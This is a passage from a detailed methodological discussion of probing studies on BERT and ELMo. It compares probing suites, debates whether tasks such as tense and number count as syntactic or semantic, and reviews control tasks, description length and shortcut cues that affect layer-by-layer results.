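The difference between syntax and semantics is small compared with the differences within each. If parts of speech, constituents and dependencies count as syntax and the other five tasks as semantics, BERT-base gains an average of 13.9 points on syntax and 11.7 on semantics, with the two datasets averaged where a task has two. Its gains on individual semantic tasks range from 4.5 to 24.6 points, and leaving out relations alone would reduce the semantic average to 8.4. The researchers described the pattern for ELMo and two other early models. It was weaker in BERT, which gained as much on ordinary coreference as on dependencies.

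Gains in points also understate improvement on tasks with a high baseline. ELMo gains only 6.3 points over the baseline on part-of-speech tagging, but that removes about two-thirds of the errors.

Much of the useful context was close by. When Tenney and colleagues let the context-free probe for ELMo combine each word with two neighbours on either side, it closed 79 per cent of the average gap to full ELMo, and all of the gap on constituents. The remaining gap was larger on coreference and proto-roles. The syntactic and semantic tasks in this suite are therefore not matched for how far away the useful context is.

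### Seventeen tasks and the layers that transfer best

The suite by Liu and colleagues also probes words in context, but each probe sees a single word or a pair of words and is linear. Different versions of their paper count sixteen or seventeen tasks. The list in the later version has eighteen labels, which become seventeen if the two labels for prepositions count as one task. They fall into three formats:

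- Labelling single words: parts of speech, detailed grammatical categories known as supertags, the three nearest phrases above a word (three tasks), semantic tags, the meanings of prepositions, and event factuality. Event factuality distinguishes "Jo didn't remember to leave", where nobody left, from "Jo didn't remember leaving", where Jo did leave.
- Marking stretches of text word by word: short phrases, named entities, grammatical errors, and the items joined by a word such as "and".
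- Labelling pairs of words: whether a grammatical link exists and which type it is, the same two predictions for semantic links, and coreference.

Liu and colleagues ran this suite on six models. On the ten datasets for which they could compare with earlier systems, static GloVe vectors averaged 59.9 and the best layers of BERT-base averaged 84.1. A linear probe on BERT outperformed the best earlier specialised systems at interpreting prepositions and detecting grammatical errors.

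They also asked which layer was most transferable, meaning that its vectors do well across many tasks. In recurrent models, it was the first layer above the input. In the original two-layer ELMo, that layer had the best score in 19 of the 21 task and dataset combinations. The exceptions were one of the two preposition labels, which did best at layer 2, and coreference, which did best at layer 0. In transformers, such as BERT, the best layer varied by task and was usually near the middle.

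To explain the difference, Liu and colleagues tested how well each layer of the ELMo models could predict neighbouring words, the task the models were trained on. In the recurrent versions, higher layers were better at this and worse at the probing tasks. They inferred that these layers lose general information as they become specialised for the training task. A transformer version of ELMo did not show such a steady trend, although its top layer was the best at predicting words.

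This finding offers another explanation for layer curves, which is that a property may score worse in the upper layers because those layers specialise in predicting words, whatever the property's linguistic level. Liu and colleagues also doubt that higher layers exist to hold higher-level meaning, and think it more likely that some semantic information is there because it happens to help with word prediction. They did not test this explanation directly, but researchers who find semantic information in the upper layers have to consider it.

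The seventeen tasks are also less varied than they seem. Eleven use labelled text from the Penn Treebank, which is mostly financial news. Three predict phrase labels at neighbouring levels of the same trees, and two others use the same grammatical analysis, one to predict whether two words are linked and the other to predict the type of link.

### What a shared task name hides

The two suites for words in context both include entities and coreference, but their scores differ greatly.

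| Task | Suite | Context-free vectors of BERT-base | BERT-base with context | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | Tenney and colleagues | 90.9 | 96.2 | 5.3 |
| Entities | Liu and colleagues | 53.5 | 82.7 | 29.2 |
| Coreference | Tenney and colleagues | 74.9 | 90.2 | 15.3 |
| Coreference | Liu and colleagues | 74.9 | 76.9 | 2.0 |

In the edge-probing version of the entity task, the probe receives a complete name and only has to classify what it refers to. Liu's probe receives one word at a time and must also determine whether the word is part of a name, and context helps much more with that. For coreference, the edge probe processes whole expressions through a small network, whereas Liu's linear probe uses one word from each. The datasets, scoring and versions of BERT also differ, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes. Someone who read only Liu's results might conclude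 that BERT adds almost nothing on coreference, which is the opposite of what they would conclude from the edge-probing results alone. A study therefore has to report a task's format as well as its name.

### The four suites compared

| Suite | Unit probed | Tasks | Surface | Syntactic | Semantic | Levels missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | Sentence vector, with one or two word vectors in two tasks | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Syntactic, semantic |
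| Conneau and colleagues | Sentence vector | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 | None |
| Tenney and colleagues | One or two spans of words | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 | Surface |
| Liu and colleagues | One word or a pair of words | 17 | 0 | 10 | 7 | Surface |

Only the first two rows are based on explicit classifications. Neither suite for words in context comes with a complete list of levels, so the counts follow the task descriptions as far as possible. The counts for Liu's suite include grammatical error detection as a syntactic task.

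Of the four suites, only the ten-task suite covers all three levels, so only it could test the full sequence from surface to syntax to semantics. The suites for words in context can test only whether syntax precedes semantics. None of the four has a separate level for discourse, the way sentences connect into a text, although the coordination inversion task partly involves it.

### Assigning a task to a level is a decision

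The five semantic tasks in the ten-task suite include tense, subject number and object number. Many linguists would call these grammatical, since English marks tense on the verb and number mostly on the noun, and the verb has to agree with its subject. Conneau and colleagues classed them as semantic because a model that treats every word as an indivisible unit has no access to the ending "-ed". It can identify the tense of "opened" only if it has learned that the word describes a past event. They acknowledge that the boundary between their syntactic and semantic tasks is "somewhat arbitrary".

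Other researchers have classified tense and number differently. Tenney and colleagues call tense in the ten-task suite a syntactic feature. A reviewer of Niu, Lu and Penn's *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* objected that tense and number are arguably syntactic or morphological (a matter of word forms), and the three researchers agreed. The reason for the original classification also applies less well to BERT, which may receive a word's ending as a separate token.

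Moving these tasks changes the balance of the suite considerably:

| Classification | Surface | Syntactic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tense and subject number count as syntactic | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Tense, subject number and object number count as syntactic | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Moving subject number but not object number makes little sense, so the realistic choice is between the first and last rows. The last row leaves only two semantic tasks, odd man out and coordination inversion, in a suite that seemed strongest on semantics. The two are similar, since both involve detecting whether a sentence has been altered, and odd man out is dubious because an untrained network does as well on it as a trained one.

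Classifying the tense and number tasks as syntax instead of semantics can reverse a conclusion without changing any score. The average of word vectors beats guessing by 39.1 points on tense, 32.1 on subject number, 29.8 on object number, 4.2 on odd man out and 4.8 on coordination inversion. Under the original classification, all five tasks are semantic and the mean gain is 22 points, so a researcher might report that a simple average retains a good deal of meaning. If the tense and number tasks are moved to syntax, the mean falls to 4.5 points, and the researcher would report that the average retains almost none. Points above guessing are a crude measure, but they can be compared fairly across these five tasks because each has two possible answers.

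Later researchers had the same problem when they ran the ten tasks on BERT's layers, because the three disputed tasks make up most of the semantic group.

Semantic role labelling, one of the tasks in the edge-probing suite, is on the border between syntax and semantics. Its core roles, such as who pushed and who was pushed, depend closely on subject and object, whereas its other roles include purpose and cause. In ELMo, context adds 19.0 points on core roles but only 8.8 on the others. Tenney and colleagues discuss the core roles with the syntactic tasks and the other roles with the semantic ones, so one dataset contributes to both levels.

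The levels are still useful despite these disputes, since few people would call sentence length a semantic property or the division into phrases a surface one. The disputes concern a handful of borderline tasks, which matter because each level has so few others. A researcher can analyse the results under both classifications and check whether the conclusion holds. If it does not, the results support only a claim about the individual properties.

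### A procedure for choosing tasks

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether syntax becomes readable before semantics in BERT-base. The following steps fix the choice of tasks before any results can influence it.

1. List the properties that the claim covers, whether or not a dataset exists for them. For syntax, the list might include word classes, phrases, grammatical links, agreement and coordination. For semantics, it might include word senses, participants' roles, coreference, the factuality of events and the scope of "every". Starting from the available datasets would hide the gaps.

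2. Group the properties before running a probe, and write down the rule for doing so. One possible rule is that a property is syntactic if a reader could identify it in a sentence of invented words. In "The florps blicked a dax", the verb is evidently past, the subject plural and the object singular, so tense and number would count as syntactic. Irregular verbs make this rule imperfect, but readers can at least see how the researcher applied it. Borderline properties should have a second classification, also written down in advance.

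3. Fill each group with tasks for different properties. For syntax, the researcher could take phrase labels, grammatical links and coordinated items from the suites for words in context. For semantics, preposition meanings, event factuality, proto-roles and coreference are available. Three phrase-label tasks from the same trees would add less breadth than one task each for phrases, links and coordination, and even a suite of several hundred datasets can be narrow in this way.
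   - Use the same unit throughout, either sentence vectors or vectors for words in context.
   - Balance the formats. In the edge-probing suite, one of the three syntactic tasks involves two spans, compared with four of the five semantic tasks. Any extra difficulty of relating two spans would therefore look like a property of semantics.
   - Draw on several text collections for each group.

4. Record what is left out, and narrow the claim to match. If the researcher finds no suitable task for the scope of "every", the report should list it as untested.

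## Checking that each task measures the property it is named after

A researcher can follow this procedure exactly and still be misled if the tasks do not measure the properties they are named after. Adding tasks does not help when they all share the same flaw. Suppose syntactic information in a model is easiest to read at layer 6, but every syntactic dataset lets the probe score well just by recognising individual words, which shifts each peak two layers earlier. The peaks also vary across tasks with a standard deviation of two layers. With four tasks, the average peak has a standard error of one layer (2/√4). With 100 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.2 layers, but the average is still centred on layer 4, so the researcher becomes more certain of a wrong answer.

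The known shortcuts affect some kinds of task much more than others, so they could change the order in which syntax and semantics appear across layers. A flaw that affected all tasks equally would not change that order.

### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

If a probe tags 97 per cent of words correctly, the vectors may encode parts of speech in a simple form, or they may only identify each word, with the probe having learned in training that "gate" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe could do by memorising. They assigned each distinct word in the Penn Treebank one of the 45 tags at random, in proportion to how often each tag occurs, and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. "Gate" might be labelled a past-tense verb wherever it appears. Grammar doesn't predict these labels,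 so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and recalling its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

The table shows their results for ELMo, with a linear probe and with a probe that has one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The untrained network has random weights but receives ELMo's trained context-free word vectors as input. Some of the control scores are the difference between the other two columns.

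| Vectors | Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Hidden layer | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | Hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | Hidden layer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

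On layer 1, the larger probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it can learn arbitrary tags for nearly all the words. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about the vectors. Low selectivity shows that the probe could have memorised the real tags, but not that it did.

Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, which restrains a network by randomly switching off parts of it during training, did not reliably help. For the harder task of finding each word's grammatical head, the control rule attached every word to itself or to the first or last word of the sentence. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent on the real task and 93.0 on the control, so its selectivity was negative. Edge probes also contain a hidden layer, which is a good reason to report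 control scores with them.

Part-of-speech probes on ELMo have higher accuracy at layer 1 but higher selectivity at layer 2, so the choice of measure changes which layer seems to represent parts of speech best. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 may have higher accuracy only because word identity is easier to read there. But the 5.4-point rise in selectivity from layer 1 to layer 2 comes entirely from a 6.0-point fall in control accuracy, since real accuracy also falls, by 0.6 points. Selectivity will tend to rise with depth for any property if a model's upper layers retain less information about word identity. It is therefore useful for choosing between probes on the same vectors, but not for comparing layers.

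Other papers question control tasks more generally. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) points out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, and asks why a probe should be penalised for memorising when learning a language also involves a lot of memorising. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags, although other tests had indicated that this probe learned little by itself. The paper concludes that the control score may not come from the probe alone. The ELMo results support this, since the same linear probe memorises better from some vectors than from others.

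Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes them as the baseline for probe accuracy, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original recipe to part-of-speech tags in African languages. However, assigning random labels to words can detect only one shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different shortcut. Its probes take a vector from some point in a model's written-out reasoning and predict whether patching it (copying it into another run of the model) will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main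 analysis beat this control, so they do more than detect position. A probing study of syntax could similarly shuffle labels among sentences of the same length, or among pairs of words the same distance apart.

### Description length

Accuracy measures how well a probe performs after training, but not how hard it was to reach that performance. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both by treating the probe as a compression method. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible.

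1. Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without any compression. With 45 possible tags, each costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.
2. Both of them train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block of labels. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.5 costs one bit, and one to which it gives 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits.
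4. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and repeat with larger and larger blocks until Bob has all the labels.

The total is the description length:

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ₊₁ | *x*ᵢ₊₁)

Here *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block and *K* the number of possible labels. The vectors and labels of the next block are *x*ᵢ₊₁ and *y*ᵢ₊₁, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the probe assigns to those labels after training on the first *i* blocks. The total is small if the probe learns the task from few examples. Voita and Titov tried a second method, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and got similar results.

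On layer 0 of ELMo, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the control task, which uses random tags (96.3 per cent), than on real part-of-speech tags (93.7 per cent). Accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors suit random labels better than real ones. But the real tags took 173 kilobits to send and the random ones took 302, because the probe needed far more examples to learn the random tags.

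Description length was also more stable than accuracy when the probe was trained from different random starts. Layer 1 beat layer 2 in accuracy with one start (97.48 against 97.31 per cent) and lost with another (97.38 against 97.48), so ranking the layers by those accuracies would depend on chance. Layer 1's description length remained clearly shorter, at about 96 kilobits against 115 for layer 2.

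### Can a layer add information at all?

There is a more basic objection to layer curves. Pimentel and colleagues define what a probe ought to measure as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the label:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label *T*, in bits, before seeing anything, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the vector *R*. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on data can increase the information it contains about anything else. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so they cannot contain more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If different sentences never produce exactly the same vectors, the vectors also contain no less information, because one could in principle recover the sentence from them.

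The same reasoning applies to each layer. If every layer preserves the differences between sentences, a perfect probe that reads all of a layer's vectors would score the same at every layer. A perfect probe that reads only one word's vector would score lower at layer 0, where the vectors carry no context, and the same at every layer from 1 upwards. The claim "syntax becomes available at layer 5" would then be false of every model.

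Probing is usually defended as a measure of how easy information is to extract, not how much there is. An encrypted letter contains as much information as the original, but a reader without the key can use only the original. Pimentel and colleagues accept this interpretation, but note that nobody had rigorously defined ease of extraction.

Their own experiments show why the distinction matters. They trained strong probes to tag parts of speech in eleven languages, using vectors from multilingual BERT and from fastText, a set of static word vectors. In theory, BERT could not hold less information than fastText, yet their estimates favoured BERT in only five languages. In Turkish, BERT was 4.2 per cent worse. The researchers attribute the results that contradict the theory to the difficulty of training a perfect probe on finite data. They also conclude that part-of-speech tagging is not a very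 informative task, because most words have few possible tags.

I find the reply sufficient for order claims, but it changes what they mean.

The layer at which a probe reads syntax best can depend on the kind of probe and the number of training examples. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained probes to name the grammatical link between two words from layer 0 and layer 6 of BERT-base. Layer 0 gave better results with up to 1,024 training examples, but layer 6 did with more. They think that probes start by learning easy cases, such as the link between "the" and its noun, and that these are easiest to learn from vectors that clearly identify the word. A study should therefore use the same probe and the same amount of training data at every layer, and check whether changing either one changes how the layers rank.

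### Can the probe guess the label from other cues?

A probe can also detect information that is in the vectors but is not the property the task is named after. Reading a few dozen examples will catch some of these cases. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) found many errors in the subject-number task of the ten-task suite and left it out of their analysis. Sentences whose subjects were Zeus, Jess or Lois had the label "plural", apparently because the names end in "s". A probe that only detected a final "s" would predict these wrong labels, and no baseline would reveal the problem.

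Other cues are harder to spot. A syntactic probe can use meaning, for example, because words that are grammatically related in ordinary text also tend to be related in meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this by replacing many of the words in sentences from the English Web Treebank with invented ones that had the same grammatical form, as in "I povicated your briticists very much". The grammatical tree stays the same, so a probe that relies only on syntax should do equally well on the altered sentences.

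They trained two kinds of probe on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT), and tested them on the nonsense sentences. The first probe's score is the percentage of grammatical links it finds, which fell by an average of 15.4 points. BERT still beat static word vectors by 20.4 points. The second probe's score is the correlation between predicted and true distances in the tree. On this measure, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank by 53 per cent, from 0.078 to 0.037, and GPT-2 fell slightly below a baseline that links each word to the next.

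Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about how much syntax the models encode, since the weakness may lie in the probes, which were trained only on normal sentences. Invented words may also disrupt the models. They report only the best-scoring layer for each model, so the results do not show whether the layer order would change. But if a "syntactic" score depends partly on meaning, comparing it with a semantic score does not cleanly compare syntax with semantics. A researcher can run the nonsense test at every layer to see whether the syntactic peak moves.

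#### Neighbouring words

Kunz and Kuhlmann examined a simpler cue. They used the vector of one word in BERT-base as input to a probe that predicted a nearby word from a vocabulary of 8,282.

| Word to name | Best accuracy (%) | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | 62.3 | 3 |
| Previous word | 51.2 | 2 |
| Two words away | 24.2 | 6 |
| Three words away | 14.7 | About 5 |

A probe can often identify the exact words on either side from a single lower-layer vector, although at layer 0 it did so only 6 to 12 per cent of the time. A probe for grammar might therefore infer the grammar from those neighbouring words instead of finding it in the vector. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that a study should rule it out before claiming to have found linguistic structure.

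The usual baselines cannot show whether a probe relies on linguistic structure or on stored information about neighbouring words. Layer 0 contains no information about neighbouring words, and random labels make that information useless to the probe. An untrained network does mix in neighbouring words, but perhaps less usefully than a trained one, so a gap between the two networks could reflect better storage of context instead of linguistic structure.

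This offers a rival explanation for the classical order. Parts of speech depend mostly on the word and its immediate neighbours, which are easiest to read in the lower layers. Grammatical links and coreference often depend on more distant words, which are easiest to read in the middle layers. The tasks would then peak in the classical order even if BERT stored only compressed copies of the surrounding words. Kunz and Kuhlmann did not show that probes work this way, and a two-word task gives the probe more information than a single vector. A researcher can test the explanation by comparing syntactic and semantic tasks that need context from the same distance. If the order disappears, distance probably produced it.

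#### Memorised examples

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, looked for repeated items in 17 datasets from the two suites for words in context. If "Google" appears in both the training and test data, always as an organisation, a probe can label it from memory. The table gives the share of test items they count as solvable this way.

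| Task | Dataset | Solvable from memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | OntoNotes | 98.1 |
| Entities | OntoNotes | 70.5 |
| Constituents | OntoNotes | 45.0 |
| Dependency labels | English Web Treebank | 38.0 |
| Coreference | OntoNotes | 36.6 |
| Semantic roles | OntoNotes | 32.1 |
| Proto-roles | First and second dataset | 5.2 and 7.2 |
| Relations | SemEval | 3.4 |

The figure for parts of speech is suspiciously high, since common words such as "that" have several tags. It may include words that occur in training with more than one label. Still, the differences between tasks are very large and roughly follow the classical order, with parts of speech near the top and proto-roles and relations at the bottom. In Kunz and Kuhlmann's experiment, a word's own identity was easiest to read at layer 0, so tasks that reward memorising words could peak early for that reason alone.

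Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed the memorisable items from the test data and compared trained models with untrained ones. The scores below are for a linear probe on the top layer of BERT-base. The scores before filtering are calculated from the percentage drops that Ray Choudhury and Kalra report.

| Task | Before: trained | Before: untrained | After: trained | After: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
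| Parts of speech, English Web Treebank | 94.4 | 63.5 | 79.7 | 25.9 |
| Entities, OntoNotes | 92.9 | 50.7 | 88.0 | 35.8 |
| Constituents, OntoNotes | 71.7 | 46.2 | 62.2 | 38.2 |
| Semantic roles, OntoNotes | 73.3 | 51.0 | 67.8 | 44.5 |
| Relations, SemEval | 56.2 | 22.6 | 55.1 | 22.4 |
| Whether a grammatical link exists, English Web Treebank | 69.7 | 66.4 | 66.5 | 62.7 |
| Coreference, hard pronouns | 50.6 | 50.2 | 48.4 | 49.7 |

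On most tasks, once the memorisable items are removed, the probe still scores clearly higher with the trained model than with the untrained one, so it is detecting something BERT learned. The last two rows are exceptions. On the hard pronouns, the linear probe performs close to chance with either model, and a task like that cannot contribute to a claim about order.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra see dataset bias as the main reason earlier studies found trained and untrained models so close, and they doubt that description length is needed when datasets are large. Their results only partly support this. Filtering increased the gap in part-of-speech tagging from 31 to 54 points, but 31 points was already a wide gap. In Voita and Titov's test on ELMo, the gap was only about 2 points (97.8 per cent against 95.7). Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above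 them, whereas Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomised all of BERT. The models and probes also differed, but every study clearly needs to define "untrained".

### Which vector did the probe read?

For tasks about whole sentences, the researcher also has to decide how to get a single vector from the token vectors. Mohebbi and colleagues ran five of the ten sentence tasks on BERT-base, using the average of the token vectors, and compared the results with those from the start marker's vector. The table shows two of these tasks. The start marker scores are calculated from the differences they report, so rounding may put them off by a point.

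| Layer | Bigram shift, average (%) | Bigram shift, start marker (%) | Coordination inversion, average (%) | Coordination inversion, start marker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 50 | 55 | 53 |
| 2 | 72 | 55 | 57 | 55 |
| 3 | 84 | 65 | 60 | 58 |
| 4 | 87 | 73 | 62 | 57 |
| 5 | 88 | 81 | 66 | 63 |
| 6 | 90 | 82 | 71 | 69 |
| 7 | 91 | 83 | 74 | 74 |
| 8 | 91 | 84 | 75 | 76 |
| 9 | 91 | 87 | 76 | 78 |
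| 10 | 91 | 87 | 74 | 78 |
| 11 | 90 | 86 | 73 | 77 |
| 12 | 89 | 87 | 72 | 75 |

A probe on the average detects swapped words (bigram shift) with 84 per cent accuracy at layer 3, but a probe on the start marker needs layer 8 to do as well. Suppose a researcher counts a property as readable from the first layer that comes within five points of the best score. Bigram shift then becomes readable at layer 4 and coordination inversion at layer 6 with the average, compared with layers 6 and 7 with the start marker. The syntactic task, bigram shift, comes first either way, but the gap shrinks from two layers to one. A researcher who used the start marker for bigram shift and the average for coordination inversion would find that both become readable at layer 6.

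To explain the curves, Mohebbi and colleagues estimated how much each token's vector contributed to the probe's answer. A few tokens did much of the work, and they differed by task:

- Sentence length: in the higher layers, the full stop and the marker that ends the input. Accuracy fell from 91 per cent at layer 1 to 44 per cent at layer 12, as most other tokens lost information about their position.
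- Tense and object number: word endings such as "-ed" and "-s", and for object number also "a" and "an". After the first few layers, the vectors for "-s" split into two groups, one for plural nouns and one for present-tense verbs.
- Bigram shift: the two swapped words. Their vectors differed more and more from those in the original sentence over the same layers in which the probe improved.
- Coordination inversion: the word "and" or "but" between the clauses, whose vector changed a great deal when the clauses swapped places, while the other words' vectors hardly changed.

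A rising curve for the average can therefore come from a change in one or two tokens. For coordination inversion, the late rise may show when BERT gathers information about both clauses at "and", which is a narrower finding than "semantics is in the upper layers". The researchers checked their estimates by retraining the probes on a tenth of the data, and the new token contributions correlated with the original ones at 0.60 to 0.84 on average, depending on the task.

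The same choice arises for single words that BERT splits into pieces. If "-s" carries most of the information about grammatical number, a study that reads the last piece of a word may find number at an earlier layer than one that reads the first piece. A study should use one rule for all its tasks, then repeat the analysis with a different rule.

### Baselines to run at every layer

Three baselines belong in every layer plot. Each needs the same probe, training data and choice of vector as the real task.

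| Baseline | How to run it | What failure looks like in the layer curve |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | Train the probe on the context-free vectors and draw the score as a horizontal line | The real curve stays close to the line. Its peak may be only noise, and the property does not "appear" at any layer |
| Untrained model | Randomise the weights and probe every layer, once with random word vectors and once with the trained ones | The two curves rise together. The rise may come from mixing in neighbouring words, which needs no training |
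| Control task | Give each word a random label and probe every layer of the trained model | The control curve is nearly as high as the real one, or both peak in the lowest layers and fall together. The early peak may reflect word identity |

In Voita and Titov's test, the curve for untrained ELMo jumped after layer 0 and then stayed flat, with the two untrained layers scoring almost the same on every task. If a trained model's curve has the same jump but then keeps rising, only the later rise is evidence of something the model learned.

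A task can pass all three checks and still depend on a shortcut, so it is worth adding two more curves where the data allow, one for test items the probe cannot have memorised and one for the identity of neighbouring words. If the task's real curve closely follows the neighbour curve, the context-only hypothesis remains a serious alternative. None of these checks can show whether the model uses the information, because that requires an intervention.

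The researcher should decide in advance what counts as failure. One reasonable rule is that a task passes only if, at the layers that determine the order, its real curve beats each baseline by more than the scores vary between random starts of the probe. Tasks that fail do not count towards the size of the suite. If three of four syntactic tasks fail, the study has one left, which is too few for a claim about syntax.

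## Turning scores at each layer into an order of tasks: the two BERT studies of 2019

To rank tasks by depth, a researcher has to reduce each task's scores across layers to a single number. Of the two 2019 studies that made the classical order in BERT widely known, one took the layer with the highest score and the other calculated two kinds of average layer.

### The best layer for ten sentence tasks

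Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, ran the ten sentence tasks of Conneau and colleagues on BERT-base. For each task, they trained a separate classifier on the start marker's vector at each of layers 1 to 12. Layer 0 would have been uninformative, because the start marker's vector there is the same for every sentence.

They concluded that surface information is in BERT's bottom layers, syntactic information in the middle layers and semantic information in the top layers. The table shows the best layer for each task, and the last column lists the layers that score within one point of it.

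| Task | Level | Best layer | Score there (%) | Layers within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 3 | 96.2 | 2–3 |
| Word content | Surface | 4 | 69.8 | 4–5 |
| Tree depth | Syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 2, 5, 6 |
| Top constituents | Syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 6–9 |
| Bigram shift | Syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 9–12 |
| Subject number | Semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 6–10 |
| Object number | Semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 4–9 |
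| Tense | Semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 5–12 |
| Coordination inversion | Semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 9–10 |
| Semantic odd man out | Semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 11–12 |

The first part of the conclusion fits the table, since both surface tasks peak before all the others. The rest fits poorly because the syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and four of the five semantic tasks each peak at one of those layers too. Niu and colleagues later confirmed this overlap with a statistical re-analysis. The average best layer is 7.3 for syntax and 8.6 for semantics, but the semantic average falls to 7.8 without the odd-man-out task.

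Several of the peaks are also too flat to place at a single layer. Scores on the tense task stay between 89.5 and 90.0 per cent at every layer from 5 to 12, so retraining the probes could easily change which layer is best.

If tense and the two number tasks count as syntax, the averages become 7.3 for syntax and 10.5 for semantics, which seems to support the conclusion much better. But the semantic average then comes from only two tasks. Both use altered sentences, as does bigram shift, the syntactic task that peaks latest. The table therefore fits about equally well with the description that information about oddities in a sentence appears in BERT's start marker at late layers.

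#### What the untrained model changes

Jawahar and colleagues also ran every task on a BERT with random weights. On sentence length, the untrained model scored between 91 and 93 per cent at every layer, while the trained one fell from 96.2 per cent at layer 3 to 69.5 at layer 12. The untrained model did better from layer 6 upwards. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training makes the model store more complex information at the expense of simple facts such as length. The early peak for length thus mostly reflects the loss of that information in the upper layers.

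An untrained recurrent network had matched a trained one on the odd-man-out task, so it was unclear whether scores on the task reflected training. Untrained BERT stays close to 50 per cent at every layer, so trained BERT's rise to 65.2 per cent reflects something it learned.

A researcher might also rank the tasks by the layer where the trained model's lead over the untrained one is largest. Subject number then moves from layer 6 to layer 9, and object number moves from layer 7 to layer 1. These are nearly the same task applied to different nouns, so a gap of eight layers between them is hard to believe.

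#### Two further experiments on syntax

In another experiment, Jawahar and colleagues took 3,000 short phrases labelled by type, such as noun phrase or verb phrase, and 500 other stretches of text. They grouped the vectors of these spans into ten clusters without using the labels, then measured how well the clusters matched the types on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.38 at layer 1 and between 0.16 and 0.19 from layer 7 upwards. Phrase type is a syntactic property, yet by this measure it is clearest at the bottom of the model.

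The last experiment tested subject-verb agreement. BERT received sentences with the verb masked, and the probe had to predict from the vector at that position whether the verb was singular or plural. The task is harder when nouns of the opposite number come between the subject and the verb, as "cabinets" does in "the key to the cabinets is on the table".

| Intervening nouns of opposite number | Average distance from subject to verb | Layer 1 (%) | Best layer | Score there (%) |
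|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 90.9 | 8 | 95.7 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 40.4 | 8 | 75.7 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 23.2 | 8 | 58.7 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 21.5 | 9 | 50.3 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 9 | 48.9 |

Jawahar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs its deeper layers for long-distance dependencies. As sentences get harder, the best layer hardly changes, but the curve of scores across layers changes greatly. Layer 1 is only 5 points below the best score on the easiest sentences, but 35 points below it when a single noun comes between the subject and the verb. The depth assigned to subject-verb agreement therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard sentences in the dataset, especially if the statistic used to measure depth uses the whole curve.

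### Learned layer weights and their centre of gravity

Tenney and colleagues used such statistics in their pipeline study, which ran the eight edge-probing tasks on BERT-base and BERT-large. They did not probe layers one at a time, because information about a task may be spread over several layers. Their first method gives the probe a weighted mix of all the layers:

*v* = *γ* Σₗ *s*ₗ *v*ₗ

Here *v*ₗ is a word's vector at layer *l*, *s*ₗ is the weight of that layer and *γ* is a scaling factor. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts them together with the rest of the probe, so each task ends up with its own set of weights. The centre of gravity is the average layer according to these weights:

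*C* = Σₗ *l* × *s*ₗ

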